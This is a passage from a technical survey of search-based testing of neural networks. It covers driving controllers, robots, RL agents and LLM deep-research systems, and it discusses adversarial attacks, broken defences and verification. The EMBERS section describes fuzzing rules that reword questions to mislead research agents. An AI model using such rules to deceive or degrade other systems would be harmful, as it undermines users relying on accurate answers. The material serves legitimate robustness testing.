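The longer an evaluation takes, the more time the search can spend choosing each strategy. If a surrogate takes one second to choose a strategy and an evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, the surrogate reduces the number of evaluations possible in an hour from 360,000 to about 3,560, so it has to cut the number needed by a factor of 101 to break even. If an evaluation takes ten minutes, the extra second adds less than 0.2% to the time, so almost any reduction in the number of evaluations is worthwhile. For this reason, Corso and colleagues recommend Bayesian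 optimisation when evaluations are slow or noisy.

A reinforcement-learning agent uses queries during training, before it can save any. If training takes 100,000 queries and the agent then saves 100 queries per image, it reduces the total number of queries only after 1,000 images.

The number and type of variables can rule out a method. For example, having many variables or unordered choices can rule out Gaussian processes. Corso and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms can be effective in very large search spaces but lack convergence guarantees.

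Reinforcement learning is most useful for sequential tests. In the two-lane driving test, the other car chooses among five actions up to 40 times, so there are 5⁴⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁷) complete sequences. An optimiser that treats each sequence as one strategy has to search a space that grows exponentially with the length of the test, whereas an agent only has to learn how to respond to each situation. But training the agent can take many simulations and is often fragile. The agent also usually has to observe the simulator after every step, while an optimiser needs only the final score.

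The last property is whether the tester wants one failure or many. Square Attack stops at its first success, which is enough to measure robust accuracy. NSGA-II or a quality-diversity method is better for finding a varied collection of failures. Even unique failures can be similar. Humeniuk and colleagues found roughly 200 unique failures per driving controller, which they could group into about 12 patterns. None of the three families directly gives the probability of failure. To estimate it, Corso and colleagues recommend importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that increase.

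These considerations lead to the following starting points. They are inferences from how the methods work, and no experiment has tested the whole table:

| Problem | Try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| So few strategies that all are affordable | Test every one | It finds the true worst case |
| Pixel changes, fast network, scores available | Structured random search | No overhead, and good steps are known |
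| Slow evaluation, up to about ten numerical variables | Bayesian optimisation | Learns from every score |
| Slow evaluation, many unordered or conditional choices | Parzen estimator or random forest | Needs no distance between strategies |
| Fast or parallel evaluation, mixed variables, varied failures wanted | NSGA-II or quality-diversity search | Keeps different strategies |
| Long interactive test, or one that behaves randomly | Reinforcement learning | Can respond to events |
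| Interactive test with adjustable starting conditions | Reinforcement learning, then evolution | Each handles different variables |

A tester can also use one family of search methods inside another. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 possible links, so there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to add or remove five of them. Their attack changes one link at a time, which leaves 4,950 choices per stage, and it can reverse an earlier change.

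As in SAMOTA, a genetic algorithm searches using the surrogate's scores, and only the most promising candidates are tested on the real network. Wan and colleagues point out that an earlier reinforcement-learning attack had to query the network repeatedly on a separate set of graphs to train its agent, whereas their method has no such training stage.

### What a fair comparison needs

The budget must include everything a method uses, including queries to train an agent, simulator runs to fit a surrogate, and evaluations to tune settings. Researchers should report computing time as well as evaluations. Every method should also search the same space with the same oracle, which the original MORLOT comparison did not ensure.

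Every comparison should include random search, run with the full budget. It should also include a simple structured search where one exists, because random search is often easy to beat. A learned search should also be compared with its untrained version, as in the experiment on reward design, to separate the benefit of learning from that of a good starting point.

Each method needs repeated runs with different random seeds, because a single run of each would produce a winner even if the methods were equally good. With four equally good methods, each would win a quarter of the time. A significance test on the repeated runs can check whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, and with enough runs even a trivial advantage becomes statistically significant.

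An effect size measures how large the difference between two methods is. One common choice is the probability that a random run of method A beats a random run of method B, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Suppose five runs of A find 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 failures, and five runs of B find 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Of the 25 possible pairs, A wins 20 and ties 2, so the effect size is (20 + 1)/25 = 0.84.

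Averages over successful attacks can also mislead, because they exclude any hard images on which a method fails. Under an L2 limit on Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues included only images on which all three attacks they compared had succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

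Finally, every method should receive the same tuning effort, on networks or images excluded from the final test. Researchers know their own method best and may run its rivals with default settings. A fairer procedure is to try the same number of configurations for each method and settle on the best one before running the comparison.

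## Failures found in driving systems, robots, learned agents and language-model tools

When a network is part of a larger system, testers want to know whether its errors make the whole system fail. MORLOT changed the traffic around a simulated car, and SAMOTA and DreamTest used surrogate models to reduce the number of simulator runs. Other researchers have changed the road, the camera image, an agent's starting situation or the wording of a question.

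### Roads that push a car out of its lane

*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) presents Deeper, a tool that searches for roads on which a lane-keeping network fails. Deeper describes a two-lane road by a list of control points and draws a smooth curve through them. The network then steers a car along the road in the BeamNG simulator, using camera images. The objective is the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane, and a test counts as a failure if more than 85% or 95% of the car leaves the lane, depending on the experiment.

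Deeper can use a genetic algorithm, two evolution strategies or particle swarm optimisation. One evolution strategy chooses survivors from parents and children together, and the other only from the children. In particle swarm optimisation, every candidate x has a velocity v, which pulls it towards the best position it has visited itself and the best that any candidate has visited:

v_new = wv + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(swarm best − x), and x_new = x + v_new.

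Here r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and Deeper sets w to 0.8 and both c₁ and c₂ to 2. Suppose a control point's coordinate is 10, its velocity is 1, its own best is 12 and the swarm's best is 20. With r₁ at 0.5 and r₂ at 0.3, the new velocity is 0.8 + 2 + 6 = 8.8, and the coordinate moves to 18.8.

Moghadam and colleagues compared the four methods with five tools from a 2021 competition, one of which was an earlier version of Deeper. These are the numbers of failures per run in ten two-hour runs, with a speed limit of 70 km/h and the 85% threshold:

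| Tool | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, particle swarm | 12.5 | 8–54 |
| Deeper, genetic algorithm | 12.5 | 7–25 |
| Deeper, evolution strategy keeping parents | 6 | 3–29 |
| Deeper, evolution strategy dropping parents | 6 | 3–9 |
| Earlier Deeper (NSGA-II) | 0 | 0–3 |
| GABExploit | 23 | 0–126 |
| Frenetic | 11.5 | 6–23 |
| Swat | 1 | 0–5 |
| GABExplore | 0.5 | 0–3 |

GABExploit had the highest median but found no failures in two of its ten runs. The other experiment allowed five hours, set no speed limit and used the 95% threshold. In it, each of the five runs of the evolution strategy that keeps parents found more failures than any of the 40 runs of the other eight tools. The best method therefore depended on the time limit and the definition of failure. In both experiments, Frenetic, which describes roads by their curvature, found more varied failures than any of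 the four new methods.

There was no random-search baseline, so it's unclear how much the evolution contributed. An improved random road generator supplied 90% of the starting roads, and the other 10% came from a five-hour run of the earlier Deeper, which isn't counted in the two-hour budget. But the starting roads can't fully explain the result, because Moghadam and colleagues gave the earlier version the same ones and it still found at most three failures per run.

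### When the same test passes and fails

Repeated runs of the same simulated test can give different results. The simulator and the network often run as separate programs, so if the computer is briefly busy, a camera image may reach the network a few milliseconds late. The car then steers slightly later, and the next image is slightly different. On a difficult bend, the difference can grow until one run stays in the lane and another leaves it. Random sensor noise and rounding differences, which occur when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order, can have the same effect.

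This is a particular problem for a search because it favours lucky scores, as it did with weight changes. Suppose a car strays an average of 1.0 metre from the centre of its lane on each of 100 roads, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres between runs. If each road is run once, the highest score will be about 1.5 metres, but repeat runs on that road will average 1.0. An algorithm with elitism may keep that road as a parent for many generations. A guided search also tends to collect tests close to the border between passing and failing, where results change most easily.

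Repetition helps but uses up the budget. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of runs needed to see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, a tester needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Few testers can run every road 22 times, so it is usually better to search with single runs and repeat only the tests that failed.

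Test results can also depend on the simulator. Moghadam and colleagues describe an experiment in which running the same tests in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, produced notable differences in the safety violations and in how cars and pedestrians moved.

### Coloured spots and missed screws

The detectors in the laptop-repairing robot process one image at a time, so Isaku and colleagues could test them without simulating the robot. Their tool, PROBE (May 2026), uses NSGA-II to lower the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its bounding boxes while keeping the coloured spot small and faint. Each run used a population of 40 for 500 generations, or 20,000 evaluations. They gave random search the same number of evaluations and ran each method ten times per image.

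The researchers compared the resulting trade-offs by hypervolume, the share of the space of possible scores that a set of strategies beats. With two goals to minimise and a worst point of (1, 1), a strategy that scores (0.6, 0.7) beats a rectangle of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Adding a strategy at (0.8, 0.5) raises the total to 0.16, because part of its rectangle is new. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for PROBE and the second for random search:

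| Detector's training images | Hypervolume | Failure rate | Failure rate on 25 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 0.1474 / 0.0935 | 26.3% / 9.9% | 42.9% / 24.3% |
| Screws and similar objects | 0.1119 / 0.0559 | 23.3% / 6.4% | 37.3% / 11.8% |
| Also screw fixtures | 0.0249 / 0.0197 | 10.4% / 1.5% | 15.2% / 0.7% |

PROBE did better in every comparison. The failure rate is the share of the 40 final perturbations per image that caused a failure. It is unlikely to be close to 100%, because the search also keeps very faint spots that do little harm. Isaku and colleagues don't explain how they chose 40 perturbations from random search's 20,000 draws, which matters because 40 arbitrary draws would be a much weaker baseline than the best 40.

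The first two columns of results come from images the detectors had trained on. PROBE's failure rates were higher on the 25 new images, so the larger experiment may overstate how robust the detectors are in use.

The first two detectors mostly mislabelled objects, such as by confusing a screw with a similar object, while the third more often drew its box in the wrong place. Some perturbations also fooled detectors they were not made for. Of all the perturbations made for the second detector, 29.8% fooled the first, but only 2.4% fooled the third. A tester can therefore reuse old failures as a quick first check on a new version of a detector, but passing that check is weak evidence of robustness.

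### Steering a robot off its track

Sohail and colleagues (October 2026) looked for a single perturbation that works throughout a drive. It consists of up to ten small circles of random noise at fixed places in the camera image. The search scores each set of circles on 51 representative images, chosen from 16,048, favouring large changes in steering and few altered pixels. The robot drives only after the search and fails if it leaves the track.

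Each version of the search ran 30 times, with 1,000 candidates per run:

| Search | Median share of final perturbations that caused a failure in simulation |
|---|---|
| Unguided, circles in random places | 53.85% |
| Evolutionary, scored on one image | 50.0% |
| Evolutionary, scored on 51 images | 57.5% |
| The same, favouring influential pixels | 70.0% |

Without information about influential pixels, neither evolutionary version did significantly better than the unguided search. Most of the improvement thus came from white-box knowledge of the network rather than evolution. The guided search also took about 58% longer than the unguided one to test the same number of candidates.

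The most useful part of the study is the check on a real robot. Sohail and colleagues took 30 perturbations that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that hadn't, and tried each one once on the physical robot. Two simulator runs per perturbation gave 120 predictions. Of the 61 predicted failures, 58 came true. But of the 59 predicted passes, 28 were failures on the real robot, so a pass in simulation left almost an even chance of failure. (Since 61 is odd, at least one perturbation must have failed in one simulator run and passed in the other.)

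The tracks may explain part of this gap. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which gave the robot less room to recover. The study reports that simulation caught 67% of the real failures, but this figure also depends on choosing equal numbers of simulated failures and passes. It would be roughly 82% if the sample had matched the guided search, where about 70% of perturbations failed in simulation.

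### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

A learned agent can fail because of a situation it reaches through its own earlier actions. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), describes a search for whole episodes that end in such failures. They tested two agents on standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart sideways to balance a pole and fails if the cart runs off its track. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car back and forth to climb out of a valley and fails if the car crosses the left edge.

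STARLA tests reinforcement-learning agents with a genetic algorithm whose candidates are episodes, or sequences of states and actions. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where the agent's estimated return for each action is about the same in both. Mutation slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole in a cart-pole task, and lets the agent continue from there. To reduce the number of simulator runs, a random forest predicts whether an episode contains a failure from the types of state that occur in it. The search favours episodes with a high predicted chance of failure, a low reward and steps where the agent's action choices were uncertain.

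STARLA and random testing ran the same number of episodes:

| Agent | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

STARLA's lead is statistically significant but modest, at 32% and 19%. It falls to 25% and 11% if the budget also includes the random episodes that formed the starting population. In Cart-Pole, a third of the episodes in random testing already ended in failure, so a search had little to gain. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect failures to be much rarer in real systems, and they concede that random testing could do better when simulation is fast.

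In a separate test, the random forest correctly classified 97% of Cart-Pole episodes and 99% of Mountain Car episodes. Yet of the episodes that STARLA finally selected, at most 45% in Cart-Pole and 17% in Mountain Car led to a confirmed failure. A search for episodes that the forest rates as dangerous also finds those it wrongly rates as dangerous, and the agent would never follow some of the joined episodes.

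To confirm some of the failures, the testers also had to intervene when the agent departed from the planned episode. They replaced the state it observed with the planned one and checked whether it then took the planned action. They consider this realistic because sensors are imperfect and nearly all the replacement states had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the originals. But that limit allows an angle of up to about 41 degrees between the two state vectors, so the states could still differ noticeably.

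Tappler and colleagues search the environment instead of the agent's behaviour. They call a state bad if it is certain to lead to an unsafe state under every policy. A boundary state isn't bad itself, but some action in it can lead to a bad state. They applied the method to the video game Super Mario Bros., where a character falling into a pit is in a bad state and the last safe moment before the jump is a boundary state.

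A depth-first search finds these states by trying one action after another, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and stopping when it completes the task. The successful path becomes the reference, and the points on it where the search backed up become the boundary states. For each test, the tester replays the reference actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent. Repeating this with the handover one or two steps earlier or later gives five tests per boundary state. Another version goes back k steps and tries every sequence of k actions before the handover, so with six actions and k = 2 there are 36 tests.

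The tester can reuse these tests for any agent on the same task, because the search doesn't use the agent. However, the tests may miss weaknesses that are specific to one agent and lie far from the reference path. When the environment is random, the search must also repeat each action. The 22 repetitions calculated earlier give 90% confidence of seeing one particular outcome that has a 10% probability. If an action has ten such outcomes, the chance of seeing all ten is about 35%.

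### Questions that mislead research assistants

A deep research system is a language model that splits a question into smaller ones, searches the web over many rounds and combines what it finds into an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EMBERS*, tested such systems by fuzzing, which means generating many altered inputs and recording those that cause failures. (The paper has a 2025 copyright line but appeared in November 2026.)

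Li and colleagues first studied 384 wrong answers to find where each run went wrong. In 65.6% of them, the system had already misunderstood the question or divided it up badly before the web search. Another 24.2% went wrong during the search, and 10.2% had the right facts but failed at the end, often in simple counting or arithmetic. From these cases, they derived nine rules for altering an input. One replaces a name with an indirect description, another adds true but irrelevant background, and a third turns a search query into casual speech.

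EMBERS starts from questions that the system has answered correctly three times in a row. A language model with web access alters either the question or a later search query in a way meant to keep the correct answer the same. Requiring the same answer is stricter than relying on text-similarity scores, as TESTNAV did for programming tasks. If the system still answers correctly, EMBERS may keep the altered input and change it again. It gives priority to inputs that led to longer runs, because wrong answers took 19.9 steps on average and correct ones 15.2.

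EMBERS produced 8,340 apparent failures across 16 combinations of software, model and question set, with 24 hours for each combination. That was 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, which builds new research tasks from live web pages, and 7.87 times as many as RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases prompts.

Human reviewers checked 384 inputs from each method. Only 28% of DR-Arena's inputs were still requests for the same information as the original question, compared with 93% for EMBERS and 99% for the paraphrases. Many of DR-Arena's "failures" could therefore be correct answers to a different question, which makes the first comparison much less meaningful.

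EMBERS has a milder form of the same problem. Its most productive rule, which makes the context of a question less explicit, caused apparent failures 66% of the time. But Li and colleagues found that the most common problem among the faulty inputs in their sample was the loss of information needed to identify the answer, which makes an incorrect answer weak evidence of a fault in the system. For example, one altered question about the Eurovision Song Contest no longer gave the year or the scores.

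Chance is another possible cause. A system that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing the three initial runs, and it would still get the unaltered question wrong in 10% of later runs. EMBERS runs each altered input only once. However, failure rates ranged from 21% to 66% across the nine rules, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

The experiment had no random-search baseline, but one of its tests was similar. In four of the 16 combinations, Li and colleagues switched off the rules that decide which altered inputs to keep and how often to reuse them, and the number of failures fell by only 4.6%. It fell by 19.9% when alteration rules were chosen at random, without first balancing changes to questions against changes to search queries, and by 27.9% when the model that alters the inputs had no web access. As in the robot study, knowing where the system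 is weak seems to have mattered more than learning from earlier scores.

### What engineers did with the failures

The most direct use of a failure is retraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter research model on runs generated by EMBERS, first on runs with correct answers and then on runs with both correct and incorrect answers. The share of questions the model answered correctly three times in a row rose from 48.5% to 54.5% on one separate question set and from 60.4% to 69.6% on another.

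Those were ordinary questions, so the result doesn't show that the model became more robust to altered ones, as the researchers acknowledge. They also didn't compare it with a model fine-tuned on the same number of runs from unaltered questions, and training on those runs might have helped just as much. The Danish Technological Institute plans to add the failures from PROBE to the training data but hasn't yet done so.

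Testers can also use failures to learn rules for when an agent is in danger. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate STARLA's failing episodes from safe ones. One rule for Cart-Pole describes a cart close to the right border with its pole leaning strongly to the right. The agent must push right to keep the pole from falling, which takes the cart off the track. In the typical run, 98.75% of the Cart-Pole episodes that the rules flagged were failures, and the rules flagged 98.9% of all failures.

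Both figures come from data in which half of the episodes were failures. If only one episode in 1,000 failed, about 93% of the alarms would be false at the same error rates. The failing episodes came from STARLA and the safe ones from random runs, so the trees may partly have learned to recognise STARLA's episodes.

Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest using such rules to set operating limits, for instance by having a monitor take over before the cart gets too close to the border, but they did not build this. A lower speed limit would be the obvious equivalent for a lane-keeping car. Deeper's two experiments can't show whether it would help, because they also differed in their time budgets and in how far the car had to leave its lane.

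## What a found worst case shows about a network

A network's "worst case" can mean the most damaging strategy that the search evaluated, the most damaging one in the search space, or the most damaging condition that the network could meet in use. In the example with blur, noise and brightness, suppose the worst strategy a search finds is (3, 2, 0), which lowers accuracy by 18 points, while the worst in the space is (2, 3, 0), at 19 points. If the camera also has to work in fog, which isn't one of the three factors, the worst case in use might be 30 points, and the search result would understate it. If the camera only has to work in a factory where noise never exceeds level 1, the worst case in use is (4, 1, 0), at 15 points, and the search result overstates it.

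Getting from the found strategy to the worst case in use takes four assumptions:

1. The search space contains the perturbations that the network will meet.
2. The objective function rises with real harm.
3. The search came close to the maximum.
4. The failure is genuine, meaning that the network's answer really is wrong.

A tester who only wants to show that the network can fail somewhere in the space needs just the last one.

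### Relevance and harm

Many of the perturbations in these searches would hardly ever occur by accident. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that changes to individual pixels are rare in the real world unless the camera malfunctions. They consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary use. For security tests, the search space only has to contain perturbations an attacker could make. The best way to show that a failure could happen by accident is to reproduce it outside the simulator.

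*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes such a check on a BMW prototype that reports 12 features of the scene inside a car, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The researchers rebuilt 53 simulated scenes in a real car, using real luggage and a baby doll. For 89% of the features, the prototype was either right in both versions or wrong in both.

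That figure is less reassuring than it looks. The results would agree 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²) even if the prototype misread 6% of the features in simulation and 6% in the car, with no relation between the two sets of errors. The share of simulated errors that recur in the real car would be a better test. In Sohail and colleagues' robot experiment, simulated failures carried over to reality much better than simulated passes.

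The BMW study also shows how much judgement goes into an objective function. The researchers chose the weights in its score after discussions with BMW experts. The score falls by 0.10 if the prototype overlooks a child, and by 0.05 each for a cola bottle and a cola can, so missing both drinks counts as much as missing the child. A tester can change the weights and rescore the saved failures, but the search may already have discarded failures that are worse under the new weights.

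The severity of a condition also doesn't show how often it occurs. Suppose one condition lowers accuracy by 40 points on one day in 10,000, and another lowers it by 5 points on one day in ten. The first is the worst case, but the second lowers average accuracy 125 times as much. Corso and colleagues therefore treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

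### When a changed input no longer keeps its label

Most of these tests use an oracle that assumes a slightly changed input keeps its original label. This assumption can be wrong in two ways. The image may become invalid, meaning a person could no longer confidently give it any of the task's labels. Or it may stay valid but change its meaning, as when a handwritten 4 turns into a clear 9. The network should then change its answer, but the oracle records the change as a failure.

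Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens. They ran five test generators until each had produced 100 failures on handwritten digits and on house numbers, and 20 on photographs, though one generator could not handle photographs. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped the images on which they disagreed. The first figure in each pair is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label:

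| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image generator | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

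SINVAD's house-number images looked realistic, but 91% of the valid ones had become a different digit. Only about 8% of its apparent failures on this task were genuine. The experiment started from only one class per task (the digit 5 or pizza), so the rates could differ for other classes.

Better image generators have not solved the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic algorithm with three kinds of generator and had 364 people judge the results. Across all experiments, 634 of 1,819 failures (35%) were confirmed by both of their judges as valid images with an unchanged label. The rate ranged from 4% for house numbers to 92% for pizzas, both with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step.

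Two studies from 2026 also found many doubtful tests. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), people accepted only 11 to 20 of every 25 digits, depending on the settings, and 13 to 17 of every 25 CIFAR-10 images, even after implausible images had been removed automatically. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reports that its gradient-based method kept the label in 79% of judgements, compared with 46% and 29% for two search-based methods. However, the 79% comes from 20 people judging only 20 images, and the 46% comes from only four images.

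### Why failures attract bad tests

Selecting failures raises the share of invalid tests. Suppose 5% of generated tests are invalid, and the network "fails" 90% of those but only 10% of the valid ones. Invalid tests then make up 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) = 32% of the failures. A search that favours failures will tend to raise this share further.

Evidence from *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that redraws photographs with changes such as a different colour or weather, points in this direction. People found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images kept their label, but that only 82.7% of 100 images misclassified by a network were valid. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the network misclassified 53% of all the generated images. If 17.3% of those were invalid, about 28 of the 300 random images should have been invalid, instead of one.

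Wrong labels can be more common among failures even when nobody alters the images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of those where no classifier predicted it. Only 11% of these shared failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything in the picture.

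Testers can reduce these problems by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, keeping changes small and having people check a random sample of the failures. Automatic validators help less. The two in Riccio and Tonella's study agreed with people 78% of the time, and they check only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed. Both accepted all of SINVAD's photographs, while people accepted 60%. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of image similarity with a limited number of human judgements, and reports an average accuracy of 97%.

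### A lower bound on the damage

Even if every failure is genuine, a search gives only a lower bound on the worst damage in its space, because a strategy it never tried could do more damage. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The gap is usually unknown unless the tester can evaluate every strategy, as Arif and colleagues did to find TESTNAV's true Pareto fronts.

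This gap can be large. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers defeated seven of nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, and later all 13 of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that they tried.

A more recent example is a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a special voting rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for each colour value. Each row below the plain gradient attack adds to the one above it:

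| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Optimised on a copy that averages the predictions instead of using the voting rule | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over repeated random runs | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The defence had mostly hidden the useful gradients instead of making the network robust. None of the attack techniques was new, so the original evaluation could have used them.

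The researchers also tested how well the original evaluation found failures. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the limit. The original attack succeeded on only 60% of the images, so it missed failures that existed for the rest. A tester whose search finds nothing can plant a failure in the same way to check whether the search is able to find it.

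Attacks can contain mistakes too. In an earlier version of the same report, the attack allowed changes ten times too large because each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The researchers now save the altered images and test them with a separate program.

### How evaluations work now

AutoAttack is the usual starting point, although it reduced this defence's accuracy only to 61.8%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced it in 2020 and reported lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two of more than 50 models, including 13 for which the reduction was over 10%. It is now the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically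 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy. A figure can therefore be corrected when somebody finds a stronger attack.

Researchers without enough compute for the full procedure may still measure nearly the same accuracy on ordinary networks with a shorter one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four parts, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and reported accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's.

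*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the advice to test an unusual defence with varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and check that they have converged. But *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an improved defence that its inventors tested only with the attack that had broken its predecessor. Passing such a test shows that one known attack no longer works, though it is little evidence that the defence would withstand a new attack designed for it. Adapting attacks takes expert time, and the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can do this work on their own.

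### Finding nothing in random and guided tests

If a network passes 1,000 independent random tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the search space, but it applies only to the distribution that the tests came from.

When a guided search finds no failures, its total number of evaluations can't be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a search tries 50 random strategies, then spends 950 evaluations around one local optimum. If failures fill 5% of the space in a different region, the 50 random strategies have a 7.7% chance of missing them all, and the other 950 may never reach that region. The random strategies alone support an upper limit of about 5.8% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The guided evaluations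 don't lower that limit without further assumptions about the network.

The share of failures in a guided search also doesn't estimate how often the network fails. The BMW prototype misread at least one feature in 61.7% of the scenes generated by a genetic algorithm, compared with 30.0% of those from random search. Only the random-search figure estimates a failure rate, and it applies only to the simulator's mix of scenes, in which drivers may wear seat belts much less often than real drivers do.

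A network that passes 1,000 random tests could still have a failure rate just below 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 failures in a million uses. Nor can a tester tell from those passes how bad the worst failure would be. A tester who wants both the failure rate and the worst failure therefore has to run both random tests and a search, and report the results separately.

### Upper bounds from verification

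Verification can put an upper bound on the damage a perturbation can do. One simple method tracks the range of every number in the network. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron computes a = x, another computes b = x − 0.1, and the network is correct if a − b is positive. The difference is always 0.1, so the network is safe. But the method uses only the separate ranges, 0.4 to 0.6 for a and 0.3 to 0.5 for b, which would allow a − b to be as low as −0.1, so it can't prove that the network is safe.

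Splitting the range of x into four equal parts solves this, because the lowest possible difference within each part is then 0.05. But splitting every pixel's range into four in a 784-pixel image would create about 10⁴⁷² cases. Modern verifiers split more selectively and track how neurons depend on each other.

Attacks and proofs can be combined to bound robust accuracy. If an attack succeeds on 4,000 of 10,000 images and a verifier proves that 4,500 others are safe, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, because the remaining 1,500 images are undecided.

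In 2020, Corso and colleagues wrote that verification worked for small networks but that those with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) still describe formal methods as resource-intensive and applicable only to a limited range of networks and properties. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact proofs about label changes, from 2026, covered networks with a single hidden layer on CIFAR-10.

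Randomised smoothing works with larger networks because it doesn't analyse their internal calculations. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and returns the class that the network assigns most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network would assign that class to at least a share p of noisy copies, the result can't change within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, the distance is 0.58.

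For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, this protects against changing every value by 0.0015, or about 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Attackers in the experiments above could change each value by 8. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the guaranteed distances as typically smaller than changes people can't see. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the network's answer for a single image, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the tester estimates p from a sample.

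### Retraining on failures

If retraining only taught a network to recognise the failures it had seen, a new search would soon find others like them. Adversarial training avoids this to some extent by repeating the search throughout training. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where δ is an allowed change to the input x, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The network therefore has to resist new perturbations at every stage, including those that exploit its latest parameters.

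Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, argue that using one fixed attack strategy throughout training limits how robust a network becomes. They use reinforcement learning to train a second network that chooses the perturbation size, number of steps and step size for each image. As the first network becomes more robust, the second has to find stronger attacks.

There is good evidence that adversarial training fixes more than the individual failures found in training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues report that defences without proofs have all ended up broken, with adversarial training the notable exception. Evaluations use images that were not in the training set and attacks that differ from those used in training, so a network could not do well just by memorising old failures.

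However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images and does not transfer between different kinds of attack. For example, Square Attack succeeded under an L2 limit against a digit network trained to resist L-infinity changes.

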